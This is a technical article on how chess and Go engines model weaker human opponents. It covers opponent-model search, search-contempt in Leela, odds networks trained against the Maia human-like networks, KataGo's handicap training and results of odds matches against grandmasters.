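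Choosing between equally good moves is a different matter. Then $\delta_e$ is zero, and any forecast better than a coin toss helps.

### Opponent-model search

Jansen's model doesn't specify where the forecasts come from. In 1993 two groups, Carmel and Markovitch in Haifa and Iida and colleagues in Maastricht, independently proposed computing them with a second search. In this method, called opponent-model search, the engine runs minimax with the opponent's evaluation function to find the reply the opponent would choose, then uses its own evaluation function to judge where that reply leads.

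Donkers writes the method as a pair of recursions. Let $V_0$ be the engine's evaluation function and $V_{op}$ the opponent's, both measured from the engine's side, so the opponent prefers low numbers. The value $v_{op}(s)$ is the ordinary minimax value computed with $V_{op}$. The engine's own value is

$$v_0(s)=\begin{cases}\max_a v_0(s,a) & \text{engine to move}\\[4pt] v_0(s,a^*),\quad a^*=\arg\min_a v_{op}(s,a) & \text{opponent to move}\\[4pt] V_0(s) & \text{where the search stops}\end{cases}$$

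In terms of the general formula, $p$ gives probability 1 to the single reply $a^*$.

In Donkers's example, the engine chooses between two moves. The first is worth 7. The second allows two replies, which the engine evaluates at 8 and 6. Minimax assumes the opponent will choose the reply worth 6, so it selects the first move. But the opponent's own evaluation function gives those replies 6 and 7 respectively, and because he wants the lower score, he will choose the one the engine evaluates at 8. Opponent-model search therefore selects the second move, which gains one point over the first if the model of the opponent is right and loses one if he evaluates positions exactly as the engine does.

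Carmel and Markovitch listed three kinds of position where this should help. In a trap, the opponent overestimates a bad move and plays it. In a swindle, the opponent underestimates a good move and plays something worse. In the third kind, all of the engine's moves lose, as is normal in an odds game. They then extended the method to opponents who have a model of the engine, and to deeper levels of nested models.

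A simpler way to model the opponent is to give him the engine's own evaluation function but a shallower search. Iida and colleagues did this with an opponent whose search stops at least two plies short of the engine's (a ply is one move by one side). A trap is then a reply that scores well for the opponent in the shallow search but badly in the deeper one. Most alpha-beta programs already search to depth one, then two, and so on, which produces a series of scores for each reply. Gordon and Reda's trappy minimax (2006) uses these scores to find traps. If a reply scores well for the opponent at the early depths and badly at the last, the program treats it as a likely mistake and may play a slightly inferior move to allow it.

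These ideas gave small gains in early tests. Carmel and Markovitch's program beat ordinary search at checkers by a modest but statistically significant margin when it had a correct model of its opponent, but an incorrect model could make it play worse. In Othello, Gao and colleagues found an advantage of at most 4% for the version in which the opponent searches less deeply, and Donkers notes that their samples were too small to establish even that advantage.

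### Mistakes in the engine's own evaluation

Opponent-model search is risky when the engine mispredicts the opponent's replies. Donkers found a less obvious risk that remains even when every prediction is correct.

Suppose the engine badly overestimates a position. In minimax, the simulated opponent uses the same evaluation function and so avoids the position, and the error usually does little harm. In opponent-model search, the simulated opponent has a different evaluation function, and if that function doesn't contain the same error, the simulated opponent will enter the position. The engine therefore steers toward it, and the real opponent enters it because it is good for him. The larger the overestimate, the more strongly the search favors the position. In one of Donkers's examples, the engine expects to get 9 and gets 2, when it could have had 6.

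Donkers tested the method in bao, a complex mancala board game. His program knew its opponent's evaluation function exactly. The table shows its combined results from 400 games with each of five evaluation functions of its own.

| Search | Depth in plies | Score out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 986 |
| Opponent-model | 6 | 999 |
| Opponent-model, only among moves that minimax rates as equal | 6 | 1,074 |
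| Opponent-model, forecasts one ply too shallow | 8 | 1,197 |
| Ordinary | 8 | 1,265 |
| Opponent-model, forecasts at the opponent's full depth | 8 | 1,367 |

At six plies, full knowledge of the opponent's evaluation function gave the program almost no advantage. The program did better when it speculated only among equal moves, as Jansen's condition suggests it would. At eight plies, opponent-model search beat ordinary search only when it also matched the opponent's search depth. When its forecasts were one ply too shallow, it did worse than ordinary search at the same depth.

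In the game Lines of Action, opponent-model search usually performed worse than ordinary search, even with perfect knowledge of the opponent's evaluation function. Donkers attributed this to the poor quality of the evaluation functions.

### A mixture of opponents

Donkers's remedy, probabilistic opponent-model search, replaces the single model with several opponent types. Each type $i$ has its own evaluation function and a probability $q_i$. At every opponent node, each type picks the reply that minimax recommends under its evaluation function, and the probability of a reply is the total probability of the types that pick it:

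$$p(a\mid s)=\sum_i q_i\,\mathbf{1}[\text{type } i \text{ picks } a \text{ in } s]$$

The engine's own evaluation function is always one of the types. In the example above, suppose the engine assigns probability 0.3 to an opponent who evaluates as it does and 0.7 to the other type. The second move is then worth $0.3\times6+0.7\times8=7.4$, more than the safe move's 7. If the engine's own type had a probability above one half, the safe move would be worth more.

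Including the engine's own type hedges against an opponent who is better than expected. It also makes the engine less likely to choose overestimated positions, because one of the simulated opponents now avoids them. This search beat minimax in two of three lines of action tournaments and did slightly better in some of the bao tests. It needed far more computation, because the program has to run a search for every type.

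In bao, Donkers's program won more when it gave its own evaluation function more weight than accurate prediction of the opponent's moves required. Donkers had assumed that the probabilities that best predicted those moves would also win the most games, and suggests that the extra weight offset the program's evaluation errors. If so, a program tuned only to win would end up with a slightly distorted model of its opponent.

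### Search-contempt, step by step

Opponent-model search needs an evaluation function for the opponent, and nobody can write one down for a typical Lichess player. Joshi's search-contempt instead uses an unfinished search as the opponent model. Leela's tree search gradually shifts its visits from the network's initial suggestions to the strongest reply, and search-contempt stops this shift early, but only at nodes where the opponent is to move.

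The method adds one number to the ordinary search, a visit limit called $N_{scl}$. Each simulation walks down the tree as follows.

1. Where the engine is to move, the search takes the move with the highest $Q+U$, as usual.
2. At an opponent node that has had no more than $N_{scl}$ visits, the search does the same for the opponent.
3. When an opponent node reaches $N_{scl}$ visits, the program records how many of them went to each reply.
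4. On every later visit to that node, the program picks a reply at random in proportion to the recorded counts.

If $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits to reply $a$ at node $s$, the recorded count is

$$N_{scl}(s,a)=N(s,a)\quad\text{when}\quad\sum_b N(s,b)=N_{scl}$$

and from then on the probability of visiting that reply is

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{N_{scl}(s,a)}{N_{scl}}$$

These proportions then stay fixed, however good or bad the replies turn out to be. Joshi calls the last step Thompson sampling, although that term normally refers to a method that keeps updating its probabilities.

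If $N_{scl}$ is infinite, the program never freezes the distribution of replies and runs an ordinary search. If $N_{scl}$ is 1, the frozen distribution contains a single reply, much as in opponent-model search. Values in between give a mixture of replies.

The limit is the same for every opponent node at any depth, while the engine's own nodes have no limit. In a search of 20,000 positions, the opponent's answer to the engine's main candidate move might receive thousands of visits, which is plenty for ordinary search to find a refutation. Search-contempt instead uses those visits to work out how the engine should continue after each likely reply. Extra computing time therefore strengthens the engine's side without strengthening the simulated opponent.

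An engine can combine the method with WDL contempt, which adjusts only position values, and with a network trained on odds games.

The frozen proportions depend on the network's policy, its evaluations of the first few positions and the choice of $N_{scl}$. They are not measurements of what people do, and the method does not check whether 30% of players would find a reply that has 30% of the frozen visits.

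### A trap worth setting

An engine in trouble might have to choose between a safe move and a trap. On a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, the safe move is worth −0.3. The trap is worth −0.6 if the opponent finds the refutation and +0.8 if he doesn't.

Suppose $N_{scl}$ is 10, and three of the first ten visits after the trap go to the refutation. The frozen distribution gives the refutation 30%, so the trap is worth

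$$0.3\times(-0.6)+0.7\times0.8=+0.38$$

Minimax gives it −0.6. Frozen search therefore sets the trap, and minimax plays the safe move.

A short ordinary tree search would set the trap, but a long one would abandon it as more visits go to the refutation. If a share $r$ of the visits goes to the refutation, the trap's average value is $0.8-1.4r$, which falls below the alternative's −0.3 once $r$ passes 79%. Extra search can therefore weaken an engine at odds chess.

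By the same calculation, the trap is the better move only against people who find the refutation less than 79% of the time. Against someone who finds it 90% of the time, the trap is worth −0.46, which is worse than the safe move. The frozen search still values it at +0.38, because further searching cannot change the 30%.

### The queen-odds test

Joshi compared the two searches in games at queen odds against one fixed opponent.

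| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

The advantage of search-contempt grows from 13 percentage points to 23 and then to 56 as the search gets longer, which fits the explanation. In a short search, relatively few opponent nodes get enough visits to freeze, so the two methods behave similarly. The longer the search, the more visits ordinary search spends improving the opponent's replies.

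The paper is a preprint by a single author, and it doesn't give the number of games behind the table, the value of $N_{scl}$ or the identity of the opponent. The number of games matters most for the ordinary search, whose fall from 35% to 25% could easily be chance if each setting had 100 games. The difference between 25% and 82% would be too large to be chance with that many games.

The results also depend on the choice of opponent. If it was a neural network searching only a few positions, its mistakes may have resembled those of the frozen search more closely than people's mistakes do. If Joshi picked $N_{scl}$ for its results against this opponent, the table would also somewhat overstate how well the method works.

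Some support comes from outside the paper. The developers of Leela's odds bots on Lichess adopted search-contempt in late February 2025. Kaufman, the Komodo developer, who also runs these bots, wrote in a December 2025 forum discussion, *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, that it gave them "a major boost in strength". Kaufman tests proposed changes to the bots, mainly against networks trained on human games.

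### When the simulated opponent is too weak

Joshi also had the engine play ordinary chess against itself, with both sides using search-contempt and 1,000 visits per move. Each side assumed it faced a weak opponent and played for tricks, which its equal opponent could often punish. Most games were draws under ordinary search, but decisive games became more common as the limit fell below 50. At a limit of 1, they outnumbered draws by more than two and a half to one.

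In one of these games, with a limit of 5 visits, White could have kept a level position by moving a rook to d1 but pushed a pawn to d6 instead. The network evaluated the new position at 0.004, almost exactly level, but the true value was about −0.82, close to lost for White. Five visits were too few to reveal how good Black's position was, and after that the replies were frozen.

The preprint's claim of a 70-point Elo gain in ordinary chess doesn't contradict this. It comes from a 100-game match in which search-contempt won 37, drew 46 and lost 17. Its opponent, an ordinary search, was choosing moves with deliberate randomness, as programs do when they generate varied training games. The match shows that search-contempt can produce variety with less loss of playing strength, but not that it beats ordinary search at full strength.

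Such blunders do little harm to an engine that is a queen down until its opponent has let it reach a drawn or winning position. They do more harm at smaller odds, where the engine starts with better chances.

### Mixing the two searches

A developer called Lucario6607 has since introduced a variable form of search-contempt, which Kaufman credits with a further improvement. In the same discussion, Lucario6607 described a more recent version in which some visits follow ordinary search to prevent most of the blunders that a low limit causes. The rest sample from the frozen distribution, and their share increases as the search goes on. The discussion includes no figures for how much this version helped.

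A rough calculation shows how such a mixture could work. Suppose that half the visits to an opponent node are ordinary and all go to the best reply, that the other half follow the frozen distribution, and that both halves count toward the same average. In the trap example, the refutation's share rises from 30% to 65%. The trap is then worth −0.11, which is still better than the safe move's −0.3, so the search still chooses it. If the frozen search completely missed Black's best reply to the pawn move to d6, the mixture lowers that move's value from about 0 to about −0.41. This is well below the level position that White could have kept, so the search rejects the move.

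The two cases differ in the size of the reward. The trap wins enough when it works to make up for a good chance of failure. The pawn move gained nothing even if Black replied badly, and it looked playable only because the search had not found the danger.

One remaining fault, according to Lucario6607, is that the search "eventually refutes itself" and stops trying for tricks. Joshi's table shows no such decline for the original version up to 20,000 positions, so the decline may occur only in longer searches, or the ordinary visits may have reintroduced it. In the trap example, the engine would give up the trap if the frozen share of visits fell below about 31%. But the developers' version raises that share over time, so simple averaging can't fully explain the decline.

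Lucario6607's proposed remedy suggests that the shared search tree is another cause. In the present method, both sides draw on the same tree, so information from the engine's deep analysis may leak into the replies of an opponent who is supposed to be weak. Lucario6607 proposes that a human-like network run its own separate search at each opponent node, as researchers did when they attacked the Go program KataGo. The simulated human would then have no access to what the engine's search had found, but the extra searches would require more computation.

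## Training a network on games against simulated humans

Search-contempt freezes the network's initial predictions of the opponent's moves, so it can only be as good as those predictions. An ordinary Leela network learns them from self-play, and they reflect what a very strong player would consider. Since 2024, the developers of Leela's odds bots have retrained the network on games in which it starts a piece down against a second network that imitates people.

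### How the developers make an odds network

For about a year, the odds bots used ordinary Leela networks with WDL contempt, and their play got worse quickly as the handicap grew. In Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, Naphthalin, the Leela developer who proposed contempt for odds games, wrote that the bots struggled without bishops because the network "seemed to hallucinate them back into existence" and overlooked the resulting pawn weaknesses. Self-play games normally start with a full set of pieces, so the network had probably seen few positions with both bishops missing and nearly all the other pieces still on the board.

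Kaufman and Lucario6607 have given the fullest account of how the team makes an odds network:

1. A strong Leela network takes White and starts without a piece. A human-like network, which predicts the moves people play, takes Black.
2. The two play 100,000 to 500,000 games and never swap sides.
3. The developers continue training a strong existing network on these games.
4. Kaufman tests the result and decides whether to put it into a bot.

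In the first version, which Marcogio9 announced in November 2024, the existing knight-odds bot played the strong side with contempt switched on. More recently, an earlier odds network or any other Leela network has played that side. The batches have grown from about 100,000 games to more than 400,000.

Even 500,000 games is far fewer than AlphaZero's 44 million. It's enough because the existing network already plays chess extremely well and only has to adjust to the handicap and the opponent. Kaufman thinks training from scratch would take millions of games but might eventually produce a stronger network.

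He calls the odds networks much stronger than Leela with contempt, and Naphthalin adds that they need to search fewer positions to find reasonable moves. Part of this gain may come from the network getting used to boards without a queen or bishops, which would help against any opponent. The developers haven't reported a test that separates this familiarity from what the network learns about its opponent's mistakes. One such test would be to train another network on odds games between equally strong players.

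Some of the benefit carries over to other handicaps. The developers put the first network, trained on knight odds, into all four of the bots they then featured. In March 2026, the bot that gives a queen for a knight still used a rook-odds network, while the two-knight handicap had its own network. Kaufman considered two knights a slightly larger handicap, but in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) he credited the dedicated network with results almost as impressive.

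### What the network learns when the sides never change

AlphaZero's network learns one way of playing and uses it for both sides. Lucario6607 explains that an odds network instead learns odds play for one colour and human play for the other, so that the search can look for moves people are likely to miss.

The standard training rule shows why. Suppose Black is to move in position $s$, and the human-like network plays move $a$ with probability $h(a\mid s)$. Training adjusts the odds network's policy $P$ to reduce the average penalty

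$$-\sum_a h(a\mid s)\,\log P(a\mid s)$$

which is smallest when $P$ equals $h$. At opponent nodes, the policy therefore becomes a copy of the human-like network's habits. Search that expects errors needs exactly this quantity, the probability $p(a\mid s)$ that the opponent will play each reply.

Training also moves the value output toward the average result of games between these two players. For example, a side that is a queen down might have two moves that both lose against perfect play. If the human-like opponent wins 80% of games after the first move and 55% after the second, and loses the rest, the moves are worth −0.6 and −0.1 to the engine. A self-play network would score both close to −1.

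If the two networks swapped sides between games, the odds network would see engine moves and human-like moves for both colours, often in similar positions, and would learn a blend of the two. The missing piece would help it tell the players apart at the start, but not after the opponent had given the material back. With fixed sides, the network can identify them by colour throughout the game.

The human-like network also stays the same during training. Unlike the opponent in self-play, it never learns to counter a trick, so training pushes the strong side toward a best response to this opponent.

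A commenter in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who was unsure of the facts, wrote that the developers train the bots against a human-like network but leave it out of the search during games. If so, any knowledge of human play that the search uses must come from the odds network itself. Search-contempt keeps that knowledge from losing influence in a long search.

### Playing Black

A network trained only as White learns to treat White as the strong side. If Leela used it to play Black, the network would predict human-like moves for Leela and engine moves for its human opponent.

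The developers work around this with a special build of the program, whose SwapColors option exchanges the colours before passing a position to the network. A position in which Black is a knight down and to move becomes one in which White is a knight down and to move. The rules of chess treat the two colours alike except for who moves first, so the network's output is still valid once the program translates it back.

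The swapped opening positions still differ from those used in training in one way. The handicapped side moved first in every training game, but it moves second when Leela plays Black, which leaves the network's side a move behind where it was in those games.

In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (April 2025), Kaufman called colour "a major issue" for the queen-odds bot. At three minutes a game plus two seconds a move, a player needed a Lichess blitz rating of 2767 to break even when Leela had White, but only 2607 when it had Black. The one-sided training can't explain the whole 160-point gap, because moving first helps anyway. Naphthalin puts the difference between White and Black in odds chess at about 100 Elo, which would account for most of the gap, though his estimate may come from networks trained as White.

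### Maia and the other human-like networks

Kaufman names four networks that the team used at first: Maia 1900, Maia 2200, "Elite 1" and "Elite 2". Some team members later made their own.

The Maia project began in 2020 as an attempt to predict the moves people play, good or bad. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) adapted the design of Leela's network and trained nine separate networks on Lichess games between people. Each network learned from 12 million games in one rating band, from 1100 to 1900.

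Maia does no search. It takes the current position and the last six moves by each side, and returns the move with the highest predicted probability. Adding even a short tree search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Accuracy was the share of positions in which a program picked the move the person had played. The Maia networks scored up to 52.9%, and each did best on players rated close to those it was trained on. The networks also predicted players' large mistakes better than Leela did.

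Weakened engines did much worse. Versions of Stockfish limited to between 1 and 15 plies matched only 33% to 41% of human moves. Every version predicted strong players better than weak ones, and the strongest version was the best predictor of even fairly weak players. Leela networks from different stages of training reached at most 46%, and each did about equally well at every rating. A weakened engine may lose as often as a person of a given rating, but it makes mistakes in different positions. Training against one would teach an odds network to aim for mistakes that people seldom make.

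The Toronto research group behind Maia released the nine networks in Leela's format, along with the code to train more (CSSLab's *maia-chess*). The odds developers could therefore run them directly. Leela Chess Zero's *Human Sparring Networks* (2025) credits Maia 2200 to CallOn84, a developer outside the group, and recommends running all the Maia networks without search. The two "Elite" networks are probably versions of CallOn84's Elite Leela. According to *ChessAgine Neural Net Integration*, that network learned from more than 20 million games in a database of strong Lichess players.

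Maia has had two successors. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier models on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games.

| Model | Design | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | A separate network for each rating band | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | One network for all rating bands | 52.0% |
| Allie | Reads the game as a sequence of moves | 55.7%, or 55.9% with search |
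| Maia-3 | One network that also sees the seven previous positions | 57.1% |

Maia-2 takes both players' ratings as inputs, sorted into 11 categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above (*Playing Dumb*, 2026). Maia-3 accepts any rating, and *Matilda* (2026), a paper on combining search with human move prediction, calls it the most accurate human move predictor to date. The Maia Chess website, *Human-AI Collaboration for Chess*, now offers a network for Lichess ratings from 600 to 2600. The odds developers' published accounts don't mention Maia-2 or Maia-3.

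### How closely the imitation fits

Players of the same rating choose different moves in the same position, so no single prediction can always be right. The model's 57% accuracy is therefore limited partly by this variation, not just by the model's errors about how people play.

An odds engine needs a training opponent that reproduces human mistakes as well as the most likely human move. Suppose 55% of players at some level recapture a piece correctly, and the rest make one of two blunders. A human-like network that always plays the most likely move will recapture every time. An odds network trained against it would never encounter the blunders, so it wouldn't learn to aim for the position, even though 45% of those players go wrong there. A network that samples moves in proportion to their probabilities would make these blunders as often as people do. The developers haven't said which method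 they use, and the choice could matter as much as a few points of accuracy in predicting moves.

Maia's training data also contain few positions where one side is missing its queen but nearly all the other pieces are still on the board, because people rarely reach them in ordinary games. Maia has to extrapolate in these positions, as the original Leela did with missing bishops. Someone who accepts queen odds also knows about the extra queen from the first move and may set out to trade pieces, as beginners' books recommend, whereas Maia learned mostly from players who won their extra material during the game.

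The simulation also leaves out time pressure. McIlroy-Young and colleagues excluded the fastest games and moves made with under 30 seconds left, and Monroe and colleagues also discarded moves made under time pressure. A player in Kaufman's discussion credited the queen-odds bot with an "uncanny ability" to produce moves that need accurate calculation when time is nearly out. The bot can't have learned this from games in which Maia ran short of time. A simpler explanation is that it plays for difficult positions throughout the game, and people handle these worst with only seconds left.

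An odds network may exploit weaknesses that only its training opponent has. In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, Kaufman describes that opponent as a bot that simulates a master for queen odds and a grandmaster for smaller odds. He suggests thinking of the odds bots as optimised against both strong humans and weak engines.

### Where human information enters

The largest share of the information about human play comes from the human-like opponents, which are trained on millions of human games. Human-like networks also serve as test opponents. This makes testing fast and cheap, but if the training and test opponents share a flaw, a new network can improve its test results by exploiting it.

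So far, results against people have roughly agreed with the tests. When the team changed the queen-odds network in July 2025, Kaufman thought the new one was probably slightly stronger against both human-like bots and people (quoted by another forum member, Father, 2025). The next upgrade, in December, used a larger network and gained about 50 Elo against bots. Kaufman wrote that early results against people seemed to show a similar or larger gain, although a regular opponent who had played about 1,400 games against the bot hadn't noticed any difference.

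Kaufman, a grandmaster, also writes the opening book, a list of prepared moves for each handicap. This adds chess knowledge that doesn't pass through a network.

He also tunes the search parameters for each new network and each handicap. In April 2025, the queen-odds bot limited the simulated opponent to 40 positions, his estimate of the level of a "fair" opponent at that handicap. He blamed this limit for the bot's occasional one-move blunders, but thought that the bot had to assume fairly weak play to win from a queen down. The developers were already adjusting settings by hand in the contempt period. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* records that they had changed the bot's published values several times. Games against people inform these decisions. In 2024, the developers were looking for grandmasters to play the new network, partly to learn what a fair opponent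 would be.

The developers' accounts don't describe training a network on live games against people. By December 2025 the bots had played more than a million games on Lichess, about 698,000 of them at queen odds. That is more than the largest training set Kaufman mentions, so a shortage of games isn't the obstacle.

But such games would be harder to use. The opponents vary widely in strength and in how much time they have, and the developers don't mention giving the network either piece of information. A few enthusiasts could also distort the data. In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, one user with more than a thousand games produced a visible spike in the results for an entire rating band. Human-like networks can supply as many games as the developers want, at a fixed level.

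That level represents an average player, and the bots don't adjust to the person they are facing. However, researchers have also modeled individual players. *Matilda* reports that retraining Maia on one person's games improved its accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points but required at least 5,000 of that person's games. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) adapts Maia-2 to individuals more efficiently, and *Matilda* reports that one recent system, Maia4All, needs only about 20 games. In principle, the odds developers could train a network against a model of a particular grandmaster before a match.

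### KataGo's unequal self-play

KataGo, an open-source Go program, trains for games against weaker players without human data. In handicap Go, the weaker player takes Black and places extra stones before the game starts. A program that plays White and assumes an equal opponent will estimate a low chance of winning, as a chess engine does when it is missing its queen.

KataGo's author, who posts as lightvector, explained the solution in lightvector, in *KataGo new run*. In a small share of training games, KataGo plays itself with unequal amounts of search. The side with more playouts (simulations in the tree search) starts at a disadvantage, either from handicap stones or from extra points given to the opponent. An additional input tells the network which side it is playing. The program expresses the inequality as a number of doublings, the playout doubling advantage:

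$$d = \log_2\frac{\text{playouts for the stronger side}}{\text{playouts for the weaker side}}$$

If $d$ is 3, the stronger side searches eight times as many positions.

The network soon learns that the stronger side wins more often than the position alone would suggest, especially in messy positions. It therefore learns to complicate the game when it is the stronger side and to play solidly when it is the weaker one.

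In actual handicap games, KataGo labels White as the stronger side and Black as the weaker one at every position in the search tree, and the network's predictions change accordingly. It doesn't reduce either side's search. The role is an explicit input to KataGo's network, whereas Leela's odds networks have to infer it from the colour.

The new version played high-handicap games in a very different style. It stopped invading all four corners at the start, perhaps because those invasions settle the position too early and make the game easy for Black. lightvector gave example games but no winning percentages, so the evidence shows a change in style but not whether the new version won more often.

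The weaker side in KataGo's training always plays as well as it can. It also keeps learning, and since both sides share one network, it can learn to avoid any particular trick that works too well. The stronger side can still benefit from a general preference for positions where extra search helps. This is still equilibrium-seeking play, but for a game in which one side can search further than the other.

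The method can't train the stronger side to exploit typically human mistakes. If human players habitually misread a shape that the network recognises even with little search, the simulated opponent won't make that mistake, so the stronger side can't learn to exploit it. The simulated opponent is also far stronger than most people who take large handicaps. lightvector rates KataGo with few playouts at the level of a very strong amateur or above.

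Leela's odds networks have roughly the opposite strengths. They can learn to aim for a common human mistake if their human-like training opponent makes it too, but nothing in their training removes tricks that work only against that opponent. For the weaker side's moves in the search, KataGo's network suggests what a weaker player should do to protect a lead, while an odds network predicts what a person will probably do.

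The Go engine KataGo now has a network that predicts human moves for a given strength and historical period, which *Matilda* describes as the counterpart of Maia. A developer could apply Leela's method to Go by using this network as the fixed opponent in handicap games.

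## Results of odds engines against human players

Before Leela, engines could compete with grandmasters after giving up a pawn, but not a knight. Kaufman, who joined the team behind Rybka, then a leading engine, at the start of 2007, describes in ChessBase's *The Dzindzi* how the team raised the handicap in steps. Rybka beat the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest 5.5–2.5, with a different one of its pawns removed in each game, and then beat Joel Benjamin 4.5–3.5 at the same odds with alternating colours. In March 2008 it drew 4–4 with Roman Dzindzichashvili while playing Black and a pawn down. That June it gave a knight to John Meyer, a FIDE Master (two titles below grandmaster), and lost all four games. Kaufman said this was because a strong player with an extra knight can win just by trading pieces.

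Komodo was tuned somewhat for human opponents and did a little better. One of its developers wrote in *Komodo vs GM Smerdon knight odds match* that he would set contempt between 100 and 250 and use Monte Carlo tree search, which seemed to score better against people at odds. Komodo still lost 5–1 to the grandmaster David Smerdon in 2020 (Doggers, *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*), even though Smerdon recalled in *Knight Slays Dragon* that he gave the extra piece back almost immediately in the first game.

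Its successor, Komodo Dragon, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters, scoring a third of the points. In November 2024 Marcogio9 called this the best result by any engine at knight odds with 15 minutes a game plus 10 seconds a move. For a match with Aleksandr Lenderman, Komodo's team offered only "almost" a knight, with some compensation for the missing piece. According to Kaufman in *Komodo vs. GM Lenderman match; "Almost a knight"*, the full handicap had proved too much for the engine even against a somewhat weaker player.

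### Leela's matches

The table gives results from the human player's side. A time control of 3+2 means three minutes for the game plus two seconds per move. Leela usually moves within a second or two, however much time its opponent has.

| Opponent | Date | Odds | Time control | Human result | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara | March 2024 | Knight | 5+3, 3+2 and 3+1 | 6 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses | 70% |
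| Aleksandr Lenderman | 2024 | Knight | 15+10 | 2 wins, 2 draws, 14 losses | 17% |
| Awonder Liang | December 2024 | Knight | 10 games at 3+2, 4 others | 1 win, 7 draws, 6 losses | 32% |
| Joel Benjamin | January 2025 | Knight | 60+30 | 2 wins, 5 draws, 1 loss | 56% |
| Fabiano Caruana | January 2025 | Knight | 3+2 | 0.5–8.5 | 6% |
| Hikaru Nakamura | May 2025 | Knight | 3+2 | 1 win, 2 draws, 13 losses | 12.5% |
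| Hikaru Nakamura | mid-2025 | Rook | 3+2 | 2 wins, 5 draws, 7 losses | 32% |
| Hikaru Nakamura | 2025 | Queen | Bullet | Drawn match | 50% |
| 17 players in Jerusalem | November 2025 | Rook | 90+30 | 5 wins, 8 draws, 18 losses | 29% |
| Jeffery Xiong | March 2026 | Queen for knight | 3+1 | 20–14 | 59% |

Navara faced the early version, which relied on contempt. In the month before the match, it had scored 92% without its queenside knight against casual Lichess opponents with an average rating of 2389, and 97% without its kingside knight against a slightly weaker field (Sadler, 2024, *GM David Navara*). But Navara, who was ranked 24th in the world at rapid chess and had prepared seriously, beat it 7–3.

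Kaufman (2024) announced in *Navara vs Leela Knight Odds Match*, before play began, that the time control could change after every two games. Navara kept shortening it to give Leela better chances. He won both games at 5+3, scored 4.5 out of 6 at 3+2, and drew one game and lost the other at 3+1.

Liang had almost the same rating, but by December the bot used an odds network. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Liang lost six and drew four of the games at 3+2, which leaves a win and three draws from the other four. According to Kaufman's *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), the match was scheduled to start at 10+5.

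Benjamin had an hour per game. In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, Kaufman called the match the first attempt by any engine to give a grandmaster knight odds at a time control slower than rapid. Benjamin was rated 2473, well below Navara and Liang, but he had long experience with engines and was IBM's grandmaster consultant when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

He won the first two games. After the first day, the developers raised Leela's search limit from 20,000 to 30,000 positions a move, and it won one and drew four of the last five games. Kaufman, discussing the match with Blass (2025) in the same thread, conceded that the improvement could be a coincidence. The final game was a draw from a lost endgame, which Kaufman called a miracle.

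The world's best players do far worse at blitz. Caruana, then ranked second in the world, got one draw from nine games. Nakamura's 2 points out of 16 were a good result by comparison. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, reported that players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 earlier games against the same version, without a win.

Nakamura then tried rook odds and lost 9.5–4.5. According to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025), he had expected the bigger handicap to make more of a difference. By the Elo formula, his two scores are about 200 Elo apart. However, he had White in eight of the 14 rook-odds games, which would explain nearly 60 Elo of the gap if White is worth 100 Elo in odds chess, as Naphthalin estimates. The remaining 140 or so is close to the 112 that Leela Chess Zero's rule of thumb gives, counting a missing rook as 1.6 points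 worse than a missing knight, at 70 Elo a point. With so few games, some of that agreement must be luck.

### The Jerusalem event

The best test so far took place on 29 November 2025, when 19 players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play the odds bots. Each player had 90 minutes a game plus 30 seconds a move, and could win cash prizes for wins and draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes the conditions as ruling out cheating. Most people played on real boards and entered their moves online when they were ready. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card in Kaufman's home, while a second computer handled the rest.

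The 17 players who took rook odds had FIDE (international) ratings from 1900 to 2463, averaging 2166. They played 31 games. Those who won in the first round moved to knight odds for the second, and a few weaker players received two knights.

| Odds | Opponents | Leela won | Drew | Leela lost | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | All | 18 | 8 | 5 | 2321 |
| Rook | Titled players only | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2417 |
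| Two knights | Various | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1743 |
| Knight | One master, one club player | 2 | 0 | 0 | |

Leela scored 71% at rook odds, which gave it a performance rating of 2321, the rating at which that score would be expected. This was about 155 points above its average opponent. Kaufman jokingly awarded the bot the FIDE Master title, which requires a rating of 2300. Because Leela played only 31 games, the margin of error is wide, from roughly 2220 to 2460. The 2321 figure may be too low, since 12 of the 17 players were aged between 12 and 23, and young players are often stronger than their ratings.

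In one rook-odds game, a player was about to force a repetition when he entered the wrong move online, and the organisers scored the game as a draw. At two-knight odds, one of the three draws came from a computer crash.

Lichess gives each player an accuracy score based on Stockfish's analysis. Nobody won with less than 97%, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. Kaufman concluded that winning with an extra rook takes near-perfect play. This reasoning is partly circular, since a player who never lets a winning position slip will have a high accuracy score. The losing scores are more informative because they show that people played quite accurately for most of the game and still lost. Kaufman says the engine usually reduces its disadvantage gradually until the human makes one serious mistake, which makes the game close, and then loses through smaller ones.

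One of Leela's two wins at knight odds came against the highest-rated player in the field. Kaufman took this as confirmation that a grandmaster rated about 2600 would be an even match for Leela at this handicap and speed. One game is weak evidence, and Benjamin had won his match with a rating of 2473, although the developers had improved the search since then. Much more evidence supports Kaufman's estimate of 2400 for rook odds.

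### Queen for a knight

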